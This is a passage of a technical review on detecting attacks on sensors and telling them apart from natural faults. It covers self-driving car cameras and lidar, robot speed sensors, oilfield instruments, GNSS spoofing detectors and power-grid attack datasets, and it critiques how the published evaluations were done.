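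Context checks can also flag natural shift as an attack. A horse on a motorway or a sofa that has fallen off a lorry doesn't fit its surroundings, but the car still needs to avoid it. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual profile can come from unfamiliar data as well as from an attack.

### AD² and the missing natural cases

A recent detector combines spatial and temporal evidence. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, studied *end-to-end* driving systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data into a planned path or steering commands without separate modules for each task. They simulated three attacks on the cameras:

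- Sound waves disturb the image stabiliser and blur the picture.
- Electromagnetic interference adds coloured strips.
- Small digital changes make the system perceive objects that aren't there.

The attacks were very effective in the CARLA driving simulator. One system, Transfuser, scored a perfect 100 on the test route without an attack and 0.13 when the attack blurred every frame. Blurring only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, reduced its score to 36.

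AD² takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. A small network summarises each image. One *transformer*, a network that weighs its inputs against each other, compares the images across cameras, and another compares them across the two moments. The detector then labels the current images as benign or as one of the three attacks.

Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on one simulated route and tested it on another. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, 1,780 of them benign and 890 from each attack. The next-best detector reached 98.1% with about 20 times as many parameters. AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per sample, which is fast enough for use in a moving car.

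The benign samples, however, were clean simulator images. Sahu and colleagues describe no naturally blurred, noisy or foggy images among them, so the perfect score measures how well AD² separates attacks from clean images. Like Manohar-Alers and colleagues' detector, AD² has no category for natural shift, so it might mistake images from a camera that has drifted out of focus for the acoustic blur attack.

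One of the comparison methods measures only sharpness, without comparing cameras or moments. It caught every blurred sample and mislabelled 0.8% of the others as blurred. The blur alone was therefore enough to recognise the blur attack in this test, and AD² may have learned the same shortcut.

Even for clean images, the test does not rule out a fair number of false alarms. Zero errors in 1,780 samples is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At 20 frames a second, that upper limit would mean about two false attack alarms a minute.

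The attackers also knew nothing about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that adapting the attacks to evade it would be difficult because attackers would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That is plausible for the two physical attacks but not for the digital one, where the attacker controls the pixels directly.

Adding natural cases to such a test is not difficult. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) did so for another detector of adversarial images, using random noise that left the classifier's answer unchanged. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms on clean images, noise of up to 8 brightness levels made almost no difference, but noise of up to 32 levels raised the false-alarm rate to 17.5%. With the threshold set for 1%, the stronger noise raised it to 12.4%. An equivalent test of AD² would add defocused, rain-spattered and noisy images to the benign class and count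 how many AD² labels as attacks.

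## Can sensors expose an attack by disagreeing?

Most of the spatial checks above look for inconsistencies within one camera's picture. A car usually carries other kinds of sensor too, and an attacker can often affect only some of them. For example, a printed patch that hides another car from the camera barely affects a lidar's laser pulses or a radar's radio waves, so those sensors still detect that car. Natural causes also affect some sensors more than others, but in patterns that follow from how each sensor works, so a monitor can compare the sensors and look for the cause that best fits the pattern. Comparing sensors is a good way to detect that something is wrong, but much less useful for identifying the cause, because a broken sensor also disagrees with the others.

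### How each cause affects each sensor

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes how weather and wear affect cameras, lidar and radar, and Khan and colleagues describe spoofing attacks on all three. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation from inside the vehicle, so it needs no view of the road.

| Cause | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Inertial sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
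| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses range and points | Little effect | No effect |
| Rain | Drops hide parts of the image | Loses range and points | Little effect, unless water coats the cover | No direct effect |
| Glare | Parts of the image wash out | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Wear | Dead pixels, damaged lens | Weaker laser, more noise | Weaker amplifier, failed antenna elements | Slowly growing error |
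| Spoofing | Projected light creates a false object | Injected pulses create a false object | Forged signals create a false distance or speed | Sound creates false motion |

If the camera and the lidar both lose distant objects while the radar still detects them, fog is a good explanation. If only the camera loses them, glare, a dirty lens or an attack on the camera is more likely. An inertial sensor can show whether the car made a movement that another sensor reports, though it can't detect obstacles.

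Wear and spoofing are harder to tell apart because both often affect a single sensor. A false object does not prove spoofing either, because pulses from another car's lidar can add points where there is no object, and a radar echo off a wall can produce a ghost vehicle.

When two sensors disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. A third sensor can identify the odd one out by majority vote, but the vote doesn't explain why that sensor differs. If broken and spoofed sensors disagree with the rest equally often, a disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help distinguish an attack from a fault. The software in many cars doesn't try to distinguish them and gives less weight to any sensor that seems degraded. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that this hides the problem without identifying the fault.

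### Allowing for brief faults

Many natural faults are brief, as when a wheel sensor misreads the speed while a tyre slips. *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) uses this brevity to avoid treating every disagreement between sensors as an attack.

One method applies to sensors that measure the same quantity. Each sensor reports an interval, its reading plus or minus an error bound, and the reading is faulty if the true value lies outside that interval. The true value is unknown, but if two sensors' intervals don't overlap, at least one of the readings must be faulty. Each sensor also has a tolerance, the number of faulty readings it may produce in a window of a given length. If two sensors' intervals fail to overlap more often than their combined tolerances allow, at least one sensor has exceeded its tolerance, and the monitor raises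 an attack alarm.

Suppose three sensors measure a vehicle's speed in metres per second, each with an error bound of 1:

| Sensor | Reading | Interval | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 9.0 to 11.0 | B |
| B | 10.4 | 9.4 to 11.4 | A |
| C | 13.0 | 12.0 to 14.0 | Neither |

An older method assumes that at most one sensor is wrong at a time. It finds the range where at least two intervals overlap, here 9.4 to 11.0, and immediately labels C compromised, even if C is a satellite receiver that is wrong only because it is in a tunnel.

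Park and colleagues' monitor tolerates some disagreement between sensors before it raises an alarm. If each sensor is allowed two faulty readings in ten, sensors A and C can disagree up to four times in ten without an attack, since either could be at fault each time. The monitor raises an alarm at the fifth disagreement. If C has also disagreed with B five times, and at most one sensor is under attack, it must be C, because otherwise both A and B would have to be compromised.

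An attacker who controls C can pass this test by sending false readings only occasionally. C's tolerance allows two in every ten, however large the errors. Even four in ten raise no alarm if A and B make no errors, because the monitor can't determine whether a disagreement should count against C's allowance or the other sensor's.

Small errors can also go undetected. If C reports 12.0, its interval runs from 11.0 to 13.0 and just touches A's. The attacker can send that reading every time without causing a disagreement. The average of the three sensors is then 10.8, compared with 10.2 for the two uncompromised sensors.

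### The robot experiment

Park and colleagues tested the method on LandShark, a ground robot that measured its speed ten times a second with each of three sensors: one on a left wheel, one on a right wheel and a satellite receiver. To set the tolerances, they drove the robot at 1 metre per second for four minutes on grass, asphalt and snow, where the tyres sometimes slipped. They narrowed each sensor's interval until the number of faulty readings began to rise steeply, which suggested that the interval was starting to exclude ordinary noise. This gave every sensor a tolerance of two faulty readings in a window of ten, as in the example above.

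They then recorded 17 more runs of about 50 seconds and added simulated attacks to one sensor at a time. One attack added a constant 0.8 metres per second, and another added a random amount between 0 and 0.8. A third, "greedy" attack used the other sensors' readings to set the value that would make the robot's speed estimate as uncertain as possible.

| Detector | False alarms without an attack | Constant attack caught | Random attack caught | Greedy attack caught |
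|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.06% | 62.7% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Window of 10 readings | 0.64% | 99.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Window of 50 | 0% | 100% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Window of 200 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of individual tests, and the monitor ran ten tests a second. A false alarm rate of 0.64% therefore means about four false alarms a minute. Longer windows removed these but delayed detection. With a window of 50, an alarm required 21 disagreements between a wheel sensor and the receiver, which takes about two seconds.

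Park and colleagues prove that the monitor raises no false alarms if the tolerances are correct. The false alarms with the shortest window therefore mean that the sensors later behaved in ways that did not occur during the four minutes of training.

The perfect detection rates don't show that the monitor can tell an attack from a permanent fault. None of the test runs included a permanently broken sensor, and the method counts permanent faults as attacks by definition. A badly calibrated wheel sensor that read 0.8 metres per second too high would set off the same alarm as the constant attack. The method does prevent false attack alarms caused by brief faults.

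### Criticism and later versions

Ahmed and colleagues raised several objections in 2020:

- The method can't tell an attack from a permanent fault, such as a cut wire.
- It doesn't consider an attacker who imitates brief faults.
- It needs several sensors that measure the same quantity.
- It assumes that a sensor reports a range of values instead of a single one.

The last objection is minor, because engineers can turn a reading into a range by adding an error bound, as Park and colleagues did on the robot. The first objection is the most serious for attribution, and the later versions of the method don't resolve it.

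*Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) partly answers the second objection by showing how to limit the damage from an attacker who stays within the tolerance. Even if every sensor uses its full allowance at the worst moments, at most three of the ten rounds of readings in LandShark's window can contain more than one faulty value. The robot can therefore combine the ranges from all ten rounds, allowing for how much its speed may have changed, into one range that must contain the true speed. This range was about 0.5 metres per second wide on average.

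An attacker who stays within a single sensor's tolerance remains undetected but can't push the estimate arbitrarily far. This guarantee doesn't cover attackers who exceed the tolerance, and the pairwise test misses some of them, like the one above who sends four false readings in ten.

More sensors may help expose an attack. Park and colleagues also simulated systems with 15 sensors, seven of them under attack, and some versions of the detector could then catch the greedy attack. They suggest that an attacker finds it harder to stay consistent with so many sensors.

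Fixed error bounds cause another problem, because a sensor's ordinary errors can depend on what the vehicle is doing. Jo, Park and colleagues found in *Adaptive Transient Fault Model for Sensor Attack Detection* that the speed sensors on a second robot were noisier at higher speeds. At 1 metre per second, the appropriate bounds were 0.10 for a wheel sensor and 0.14 for the satellite receiver, so their readings could differ by up to 0.24 without counting as a disagreement.

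The robot then slowed to 0.4 metres per second, and a simulated attack added 0.22 to the speed reported by the receiver. The monitor did not detect the attack, even though the added error was more than half the true speed. With bounds suited to the lower speed (0.04 and 0.11, which allow a difference of only 0.15), the monitor detected it quickly. Neither set of bounds led to a false alarm.

### Whether one sensor still fits the others

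Sensors that measure different things can also check each other if their readings usually move together. In *Feature Shift Detection*, Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) test whether each sensor still has its usual relationship to the rest, to find out whether anything has changed and, if so, in which sensor.

Testing each sensor separately would miss an attacker who replays yesterday's readings. The replayed values have the sensor's normal distribution, but they no longer follow the other sensors' current readings. In symbols, P(*x*ⱼ) stays the same, while P(*x*ⱼ | all the other readings) changes.

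Suppose two thermometers in neighbouring rooms have normally distributed readings, scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is 0.9 and the first reads 2, the second should read about 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A replayed reading of −1 from the second thermometer looks ordinary by itself, but it is more than six standard deviations from the expected value. If the correlation were 0.3, the expected reading would be 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.95, and −1 would hardly stand out.

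To test many sensors efficiently, Kulinski and colleagues fit one probability model to the reference data and another to recent data. For each sensor, they compare how steeply the log probability changes in the two models as that sensor's reading varies and the others stay fixed. This slope depends only on the sensor's relationship to the others, and a single calculation gives the slopes for every sensor.

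In simulations with 25 sensors, the attack scrambled the order of one sensor's readings, which preserved the values but broke their link to the other sensors' readings. The method identified the attacked sensor in 96% of attacks when the other sensors were most informative about it, but in only 13% when they were least informative. A test that examined each sensor separately identified essentially none of the attacked sensors.

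The method did much worse on real data, where the relationships between sensors also change naturally. With the original alarm threshold, the monitor raised an alarm in every test, with or without an attack. Kulinski and colleagues then reset the threshold using stretches of clean data in their original order, to allow for normal change over time. They tested each record both in its real order and shuffled in time. Shuffling kept the links between the sensors but removed gradual natural change.

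| Data | Attacks detected, shuffled record | Attacks detected, real order |
|---|---|---|
| Household energy sensors | 96% | 9% |
| Gas sensors in a home | 100% | 2% |
| Daily COVID-19 deaths in ten US states | 83% | 0% |

When the data was kept in its real order, natural change was so large that it hid nearly all the attacks. A more flexible probability model detected 63% of attacks on the energy data, but only 55% of its alarms were correct, compared with 50% if it had raised an alarm every time. Kulinski and colleagues conclude that telling harmful from harmless change is difficult without further assumptions, and sometimes impossible.

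Even the good results assume an attacker who can't use the other sensors' readings. An attacker who can read a neighbouring thermometer, for example, can send a false temperature that fits that reading.

### Adding knowledge of the causes

Known physical relationships between sensor readings can supply some of the missing assumptions. For example, the flow in a pipe shared by several oil wells must equal the sum of the flows from those wells. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, simulated four wells with 15 instruments. Their monitor checks twelve such relationships, and a classifier trained on labelled examples uses the violations to attribute a problem to a fault, the weather or an attack.

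The simulation gave each cause a typical pattern. Most faults affected one instrument, and weather affected several in step with temperature or dust levels. Most attacks affected several instruments connected to the same network gateway.

| Cause | Detected | Correct cause at the alarm | Correct cause six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 91% | 74% | 79% |
| Weather | 96% | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 42% | 73% |

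The monitor detected every attack, usually within two hours, but at first classified most of them as faults or weather. Removing the physical relationships lowered the classifier's overall score from 0.82 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Information about which instruments disagreed and which shared a gateway added less than 0.01, even though the simulated attacks were designed around shared gateways.

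In the simulation, a drifting instrument and a gradual attack on one instrument looked almost the same, so some mistakes were unavoidable. Aljumaily and colleagues also tested an attacker who kept the physical relationships nearly intact. The monitor raised an alarm in 45% of those cases but attributed only 2% to an attack.

The monitor made the opposite error when it was moved to another simulated oilfield, where it labelled every alarm an attack. The new site had different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments. Re-estimating the relationships from 60 normal three-day records restored the monitor's accuracy. But all the sites followed the same simulated physics, so moving between real oilfields would probably be harder.

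### When camera and lidar agree on a false object

Self-driving cars combine camera and lidar data mainly to perceive the road more accurately. This *sensor fusion* doesn't necessarily check one sensor against the other. When the two conflict, a fusion model may accept the false reading and keep no record of the conflict. Khan and colleagues found that few of the 48 studies they reviewed involved attacks on fusion, and that defences rarely considered consistency between sensors.

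Sensor fusion blocks some attacks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues stress that a false reading is dangerous only if it survives fusion and later processing. Lidar spoofing equipment can inject only a limited number of points, within a narrow angle, and faking an object less than 5 metres from a modern sensor remains difficult. But a fake vehicle further away may be enough for an attack to succeed if its movement leads the car's software to predict a collision.

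Attackers can also exploit what a sensor doesn't measure. A single camera measures an object's direction but doesn't directly measure its distance. False lidar points anywhere along the line from the camera to a real car are therefore consistent with the camera image, and they can make the car seem nearer or further away. Khan and colleagues review this "frustum" attack and physical objects designed to mislead several sensors at once.

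Comparing camera and lidar data would not expose a fake object that appears in both, because the two sensors agree. Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated this kind of attack in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, using 400 scenes from KITTI, a set of driving recordings. In each scene, they pasted a car or a pedestrian into the camera image and added a matching cluster of lidar points 20 to 40 metres ahead. A detector built on PointPillars, a neural network for lidar data, accepted 342 of the fakes (85.5%), including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians.

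The experiment is weaker evidence about real attacks than its success rate suggests, because Khan and Hasan used no physical spoofing equipment. A real attacker would have to project the image and inject the lidar points within tens of milliseconds of each other, and keep them aligned as the car moved. The fakes were also copies of real objects from other scenes, which a good detector ought to recognise.

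Khan and Hasan report no trials with the false object in only one sensor, so the effect of agreement between the sensors is unknown. The lidar points might have fooled the detector just as often without the pasted picture. A radar might still expose such a false object, since neither projected light nor injected laser pulses produce a radio echo.

### Shared weaknesses and independent channels

Agreement between sensors is convincing only if the same cause is unlikely to affect them all. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each of three sensors. If these compromises are independent, the chance of compromising all three is one in a million. If all three sensors send their data through one gateway that the attacker has a 1% chance of compromising, the chance is at least 1%. A shared data channel can also help an attacker who controls only one sensor. The greedy attack on LandShark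 required the other sensors' readings, which an attacker could obtain if all the sensors used the same data bus.

Natural causes can also affect several sensors at once. LandShark's wheel sensors both read too high when the tyres slip on snow. If both wheels slip by a similar amount for long enough, their sensors agree with each other but not with the satellite receiver. Park and colleagues' rule, which assumes that at most one sensor is under attack, would then flag the receiver as attacked, even though it is the only sensor giving the right speed.

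One remedy is to count sensors that share a weakness as a single vote. The wheel sensors and the receiver would then be tied, and the monitor would have to leave the cause undecided. Another remedy is to add a sensor that works differently and has its own connection, such as a radar that measures speed over the ground. It could break the tie on snow, and an attacker would have to compromise it separately.

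Cause and effect can provide a further check. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a failure in a tank's inlet valve changes the flow reading, but a failed flow sensor does not affect the valve. An attacker who wants a false flow reading to look genuine must also falsify the valve's status. Ahmed and colleagues propose using this difference to separate faults from attacks but did not test it. The check would provide little protection if the valve and the flow sensor reported through the same compromised controller.

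## How well do satellite receivers and power grids make the distinction?

Few of the experiments described so far test natural disturbances and attacks together, but researchers in satellite positioning and power grids have worked on that comparison for more than a decade. Satellite receivers can separate attacks from ordinary signal reflections very well, although they often get the type of attack wrong and can't tell a deliberate transmission from an accidental one. The published power-grid scores are about as high, but they fall most of the way to chance when researchers test on separate recordings.

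### What a satellite receiver measures

A satellite receiver works out its position from the travel times of signals sent by satellites more than 20,000 km away. Each satellite repeats a known code. Its signal arrives weaker than the background noise, so the receiver slides its own copy of the code along the incoming data and measures how well the two match at each delay. A plot of the match against delay shows a symmetrical, roughly triangular *correlation peak*, whose position gives the travel time.

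The main natural disturbance is *multipath*, in which reflections from buildings arrive just after the direct signal and skew the peak. Jamming buries the signal in noise. In the most studied kind of spoofing, a *carry-off* attack, the spoofer lines up a forged signal with the real one at slightly higher power, then slowly drags the receiver's tracking away. Civil signals follow published standards, so they are easy to forge.

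### Why power and distortion work better together

*GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (Wesson, Gross and colleagues, 2017) describes the Power-Distortion (PD) detector, which many receivers could run after a software update. It measures total received power and the asymmetry of the correlation peak, calculated as the difference between the peak's values at two points equally far from its centre.

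Neither measurement is enough alone. Spoofing raises the received power, but so does a solar radio burst or a small illegal jammer in a passing car. If the operator raises the alarm threshold to tolerate these, weak spoofing goes undetected. A forged signal distorts the peak when it is about as strong as the real one, but reflections also distort the peak. A spoofer can also avoid distortion by transmitting at high power. The receiver then turns down its gain to keep the overall level constant, the real signal is lost in the noise, and the forged signal produces a clean peak.

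| Cause | Received power | Correlation peak |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | Normal | Symmetrical |
| Multipath | Close to normal | Slightly or moderately distorted |
| Weak spoofing | Slightly high | Often strongly distorted |
| Strong spoofing | High | Nearly clean |
| Jamming | High | Nearly clean |

A spoofer will find it hard to avoid both alarms. A forged signal needs roughly 10% more power than the real one to capture the receiver reliably. It distorts the peak noticeably until it is about ten times as strong as the real one, and by then the extra power is obvious. Reflections are usually much weaker. In Wesson and colleagues' simulations of city streets, the strongest reflection typically had less than 1% of the direct signal's power.

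### From measurements to a decision

The PD detector chooses the explanation with the lowest expected penalty, which depends on how common each cause is and how serious each mistake is. Wesson and colleagues assumed that 60% of observations have no interference, 20% have multipath, 15% have jamming and 5% have spoofing. Their basic scheme sets a penalty of 1 for missing a spoofing attack and 0.4 for a false attack alarm. The penalty for confusing spoofing with jamming is only 0.2, because the receiver withholds its position in either case.

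Suppose the only possible explanations are multipath and spoofing. Raising the alarm incurs a loss of 0.4 if the cause is multipath, and staying silent incurs a loss of 1 if it is spoofing. The detector should therefore raise the alarm when spoofing is more than 0.4 times as probable as multipath. Before any measurement, it is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 times as probable, so an alarm requires a likelihood ratio above 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. This threshold is low because the assumed rate of spoofing is deliberately high. If spoofing were a hundred times rarer, the ratio would have to exceed 160.

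Wesson and colleagues used simulation to find the best rule for choosing among the four explanations from the two measurements. They generated two million pairs of power and distortion values and divided the plane into small cells. They first labeled each cell with its most frequent cause, then moved the boundaries between labels, one cell at a time, for as long as this reduced the average penalty.

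The final version also varied the penalty for each error with the harm done. Mild multipath barely affects the calculated position, so the penalty for missing it is almost zero, and the detector labels most multipath "no interference".

### Results on recorded signals

Wesson and colleagues tested the detector on 27 recordings, which gave over 900,000 separate tests. Excluding one especially subtle attack, it raised an alarm in every test during spoofing or jamming. The false alarm rate was zero on clean signals and 0.57% in the multipath tests.

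At ten tests a second, a false alarm rate of 0.57% still produces about three false alarms a minute for each satellite signal in a dense city. Wesson and colleagues calculate that requiring six signals to trigger together would cut this to one false alarm every 2.5 years. They assume that reflections affect each signal independently, but one large building may reflect several at once.

The detector was much worse at identifying the type of attack, and labelled 82% of the spoofing as jamming. It could identify spoofing correctly mainly while the forged signal was pulling away from the real one, because the two signals then distort the peak. At the start of a carry-off attack, they line up so well that the peak keeps its shape. Once they are far apart, they no longer interact and the distortion fades.

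Wesson and colleagues excluded two kinds of data, which makes their natural cases easier than those a car would meet. When a building blocks the direct signal, a reflection can be the stronger of the two, and they say that multipath then cannot reliably be told apart from weak spoofing. This overlap limits any monitor. Their rule excludes signals that have lost more than about three quarters of their power without a rise in total power. In the simulations, it excluded up to 90% of moments for a satellite low in the sky, but under 1% for one nearly overhead. They also removed brief spikes of unintentional interference from the city recordings, because the detector would have labelled them "jamming".

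The attacks are also less varied than the number of tests suggests. Apart from the subtle attack, there are five spoofing attacks, all from a laboratory, and four jamming recordings made with a single device.

### The PD-ML detector

*Maximum-Likelihood Power-Distortion Monitoring for GNSS Signal Authentication* (Gross, Kilic and Humphreys, 2018) replaces the two-point distortion measure. Its PD-ML detector samples the correlation peak at 11 points, fits the shape that a single undisturbed signal would give, and measures the difference between the samples and the fit. It can therefore detect distortion further from the centre of the peak, and small tracking errors no longer register as distortion, but it needs more computation.

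The table gives the results on simulated signals. Each column covers one true cause and shows how often the detector chose each label.

| Detector's label | No interference | Multipath | Spoofing | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 99.5% | 90.8% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| Multipath | 0% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Spoofing | 0.4% | 2.1% | 84.6% | 1.6% |
| Jamming | 0.1% | 0.05% | 7.5% | 98.1% |

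The detector labeled 84.6% of spoofed cases as spoofing, 7.5% as jamming, and the other 7.9% as harmless (either multipath or no interference). It labeled 2.1% of multipath cases as spoofing, so the "spoofing" label was about 40 times as likely under spoofing as under multipath. The label is therefore strong evidence of spoofing rather than multipath, especially as the simulated spoofer was designed to resemble multipath.

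Gross and colleagues then ran PD-ML on the same 27 recordings, again treating the subtle attack separately:

| Result on the recordings | PD | PD-ML |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing labelled "spoofing" | 18% | 83% |
| Spoofing labelled "jamming" | 82% | 17% |
| Jamming labelled "spoofing" | 0% | 22% |
| Multipath labelled as an attack | 0.57% | 0.31% |
| Multipath labelled "multipath" | 12% | 56% |
| Clean signals labelled "multipath" | 0% | 15% |

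PD-ML recognises spoofing better and raises fewer false attack alarms than the original detector, but part of the improvement comes from using the "spoofing" label more often. PD-ML labelled more than a fifth of the jamming as spoofing, while the original detector identified all of it correctly.

Both did worse on the subtle attack, in which the spoofer began by cancelling part of the real signal. PD labelled 24% of the attack harmless and PD-ML labelled 34% harmless, though both caught it soon after the forged signal began to pull away from the real one. Wesson and colleagues consider such an attack extremely difficult outside a laboratory, because the spoofer must know the signal's path to the antenna to within centimetres.

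### Cheap receivers at Jammertest

*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (Kriezis, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach, tried at Stanford with receivers that cost under $400. An airport could install dozens of them, whereas the nine-station system at Madrid's airport costs millions of euros.

These receivers don't provide the shape of the correlation peak, so Kriezis and colleagues compare received power with each signal's strength relative to the noise. Jamming adds noise, and in their laboratory test each extra decibel of received power lowered that ratio by about a decibel. A spoofed signal may instead stay too strong for the noise around it.

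Relative strength alone is an unreliable sign of interference. Buildings that block part of the sky, reflections, and *scintillation* (a rapid flickering of signals caused by irregularities in the upper atmosphere) all lower it and can look like jamming. Websites that use aircraft reports to map interference raise false alarms for this reason. But none of these effects adds much power, so the Stanford method uses received power alone to detect interference and relative strength only to identify the kind.

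Outdoors, the power reading drifted naturally, falling during the day and rising at night because heat weakens the receiver's amplifiers. Kriezis and colleagues corrected for this with more than 300,000 readings, taken throughout the year at receiver temperatures from 7 to 52°C. They set the alarm to trigger at 1.92 decibels above normal, aiming for one false alarm in a million seconds, or about one every 12 days.

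They tested the method at Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where the organisers transmit real interference on a published schedule. On the first day in 2024 the transmitters jammed the signals, and on the second they also spoofed receivers by rebroadcasting genuine satellite signals. The table gives the range across three or four receivers. One version of the method used ordinary GPS satellites, and the other used an *SBAS* satellite, which broadcasts corrections and stays fixed in the sky, so its signal strength is steady.

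| Transmission | Interference detected | Correct type, SBAS | Correct type, GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming on one frequency | 99.7–100% | 99.7–100% | 99–100% |
| Jamming that sweeps across frequencies | 99.5–99.8% | 50–99.8% | 95–99% |
| Jamming with a satellite-like code | 99.7–99.9% | 50–99.8% | 74–96% |
| Spoofing | 99.7–99.9% | 53–67% | 0–3% |

Detection was nearly perfect, but identifying spoofing was less accurate, as with the original PD detector. In two of the seven spoofing scenarios, the receiver shown in detail never locked onto the forged signals, so it had nothing to classify. GPS did worse because its signal strength varies as the satellites move, so a forged signal has to be very strong to stand out.

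A few hours of recording can't confirm that the method meets a target of one false alarm in 12 days. The receivers also had an open view of the sky, so the test is weak evidence that the method works near tall buildings or during scintillation.

### Accidental jamming and spoofing

Even a perfect "jamming" or "spoofing" label describes the signal, not the intent behind it. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, describe an accident at a satellite navigation conference in Portland in 2017. Someone failed to shut down a signal simulator properly, and phones within about ten metres locked onto its false satellite signals and reported the wrong date or time.

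Accidental jamming is more common. The spikes that Wesson and colleagues removed from the city recordings were unintentional, and Kriezis and colleagues warn that a powerful new navigation signal could be mistaken for interference under their power measurement. The original PD detector labeled most spoofing as "jamming" and would have given those spikes the same label, so an operator who sees it still has to find the signal's source. The low false alarm rates in these experiments apply to reflections, not to every natural cause.

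### The power-grid dataset

Grid operators face a similar problem when a line suddenly disconnects, because lightning may have caused a short circuit or an attacker may have sent a false command. In *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination* (2014), researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Mississippi State University tested whether classifiers could help operators tell the difference. They observed that human judgement is less reliable during an attack because the attacker is trying to deceive the operator.

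The public dataset from this work comes from a small test grid with two generators, two power lines and four protective relays, which open circuit breakers when they sense a fault. Each row has 128 values, mostly voltages, currents and other electrical measurements, along with 12 from security and control logs. *Real-Time Power System Event Detection* (2022) lists the 37 simulated scenarios:

| Class | Scenarios |
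|---|---|
| No event | 1 of normal operation |
| Natural event | 6 short circuits, 2 of line maintenance |
| Attack | 6 of false commands to open a breaker, 16 of altered relay settings, 6 of false measurements |

The "natural" class includes planned maintenance, so it means "not an attack". In the false-measurement scenarios, the attacker changes the readings to imitate a real short circuit, which makes the dataset a hard test of attribution. Its proportions are unrealistic, though, because about 71% of the 78,377 rows are attacks, 23% are natural events and 6% are normal operation. *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Online Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that this contradicts the usual belief that attacks are rare.

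Reported scores have been high. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) examined five earlier studies with accuracy or macro-F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.94, on somewhat different tasks. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events caught, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In *Machine Learning to detect cyber-attacks*, Tuyizere and Ihabwikuzo (2023) reached 90.6% accuracy on the three classes, using 2% of the data plus synthetic examples of the rarer classes.

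### Do the training and test data overlap?

The dataset consists of 15 files, and neighbouring rows within a file are often almost identical. All five studies that Islam and Shihavuddin examined used rows from every file for both training and testing. When Islam and Shihavuddin divided the rows at random, 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training data, usually from a few positions away in the same file.

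They then trained on some files and tested on others. The same model, with the task reduced to attack or natural, scored as follows:

| How the data were divided | Test rows with a near-copy in training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows from all files | 45.8% | 0.905 |
| Random rows within each file | 46.0% | 0.906 |
| Whole files held out | 5.0% | 0.594 |

Random guessing in proportion to class frequencies scores about 0.50, so most of the model's apparent skill disappeared. Retuning it for the new split raised the score by less than 0.01. The score dropped mainly because the model now labelled most natural events as attacks, so an operator using it would get a false alarm for most ordinary faults.

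Even when whole files are held out, the model has already been trained on nearly every type of fault and attack in the test, because each file contains 36 or 37 of the same 37 scenarios. The score of 0.594 may therefore still overstate how well the model would do on an unfamiliar fault. A stricter test would hold out whole scenarios, perhaps by training on short circuits in one line and testing on short circuits in the other.

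Rashid, Hira and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Early, Stay Simple*, point out the same repetition. They divided the data into five classes, including three types of attack, and held out whole files. None of their models exceeded a macro-F1 of 0.45. They suggest that the repeated scenarios and the false measurements designed to look like faults may explain the low scores, but they haven't measured how much each contributes.

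The easier way of dividing the data is still in use. *PTMTD* (2026) presents a new neural network for this dataset and splits the pooled rows 80/20 between training and testing. It scales each measurement using only the training rows, to keep information about the test rows out of the model, but this doesn't help if the training set contains a near-copy of a test row.

Rashid and colleagues also used newer recordings, from a simulated digital substation at TU Delft in the Netherlands, with more encouraging results. The six classes covered normal operation, physical faults and several attacks. When whole recordings were held out for testing, the average macro-F1 was 0.91 with electrical measurements, computer resource data and network traffic, and 0.87 with network traffic alone. Some of these attacks inject messages into the substation's network, so the traffic can reveal them directly, as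 comparing sent and received commands did in Taheri and colleagues' method. The result depends on having that traffic and on the attacks leaving traces in it.

### Why these fields have an advantage

A satellite receiver has an exact copy of the signal's code and can calculate the shape of an undisturbed peak, so it can measure any departure from that shape. A car's camera has no such reference, because nobody knows in advance what the next street will look like.

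Physics also limits what natural causes can do to the signal. A reflection travels further than the direct signal, so it always arrives later, and it is weaker unless something blocks the direct path. Wesson and colleagues built these limits into their simulations because they worried that a detector based only on recordings would fail in conditions missing from those recordings. Grid engineers also have good physical models, but these don't identify a cause by themselves. On two simulated grids, Islam and Shihavuddin found that the standard check for bad data flagged every set of readings changed without regard to the physics, including those changed by random noise.

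Both fields can also stage attacks and label them accurately, in a laboratory, on a test grid or at Jammertest. A car maker, by contrast, has plenty of footage of fog but very little of real attacks. However, the grid dataset shows that accurate labels aren't enough if the same few scenarios appear in both the training and test data.

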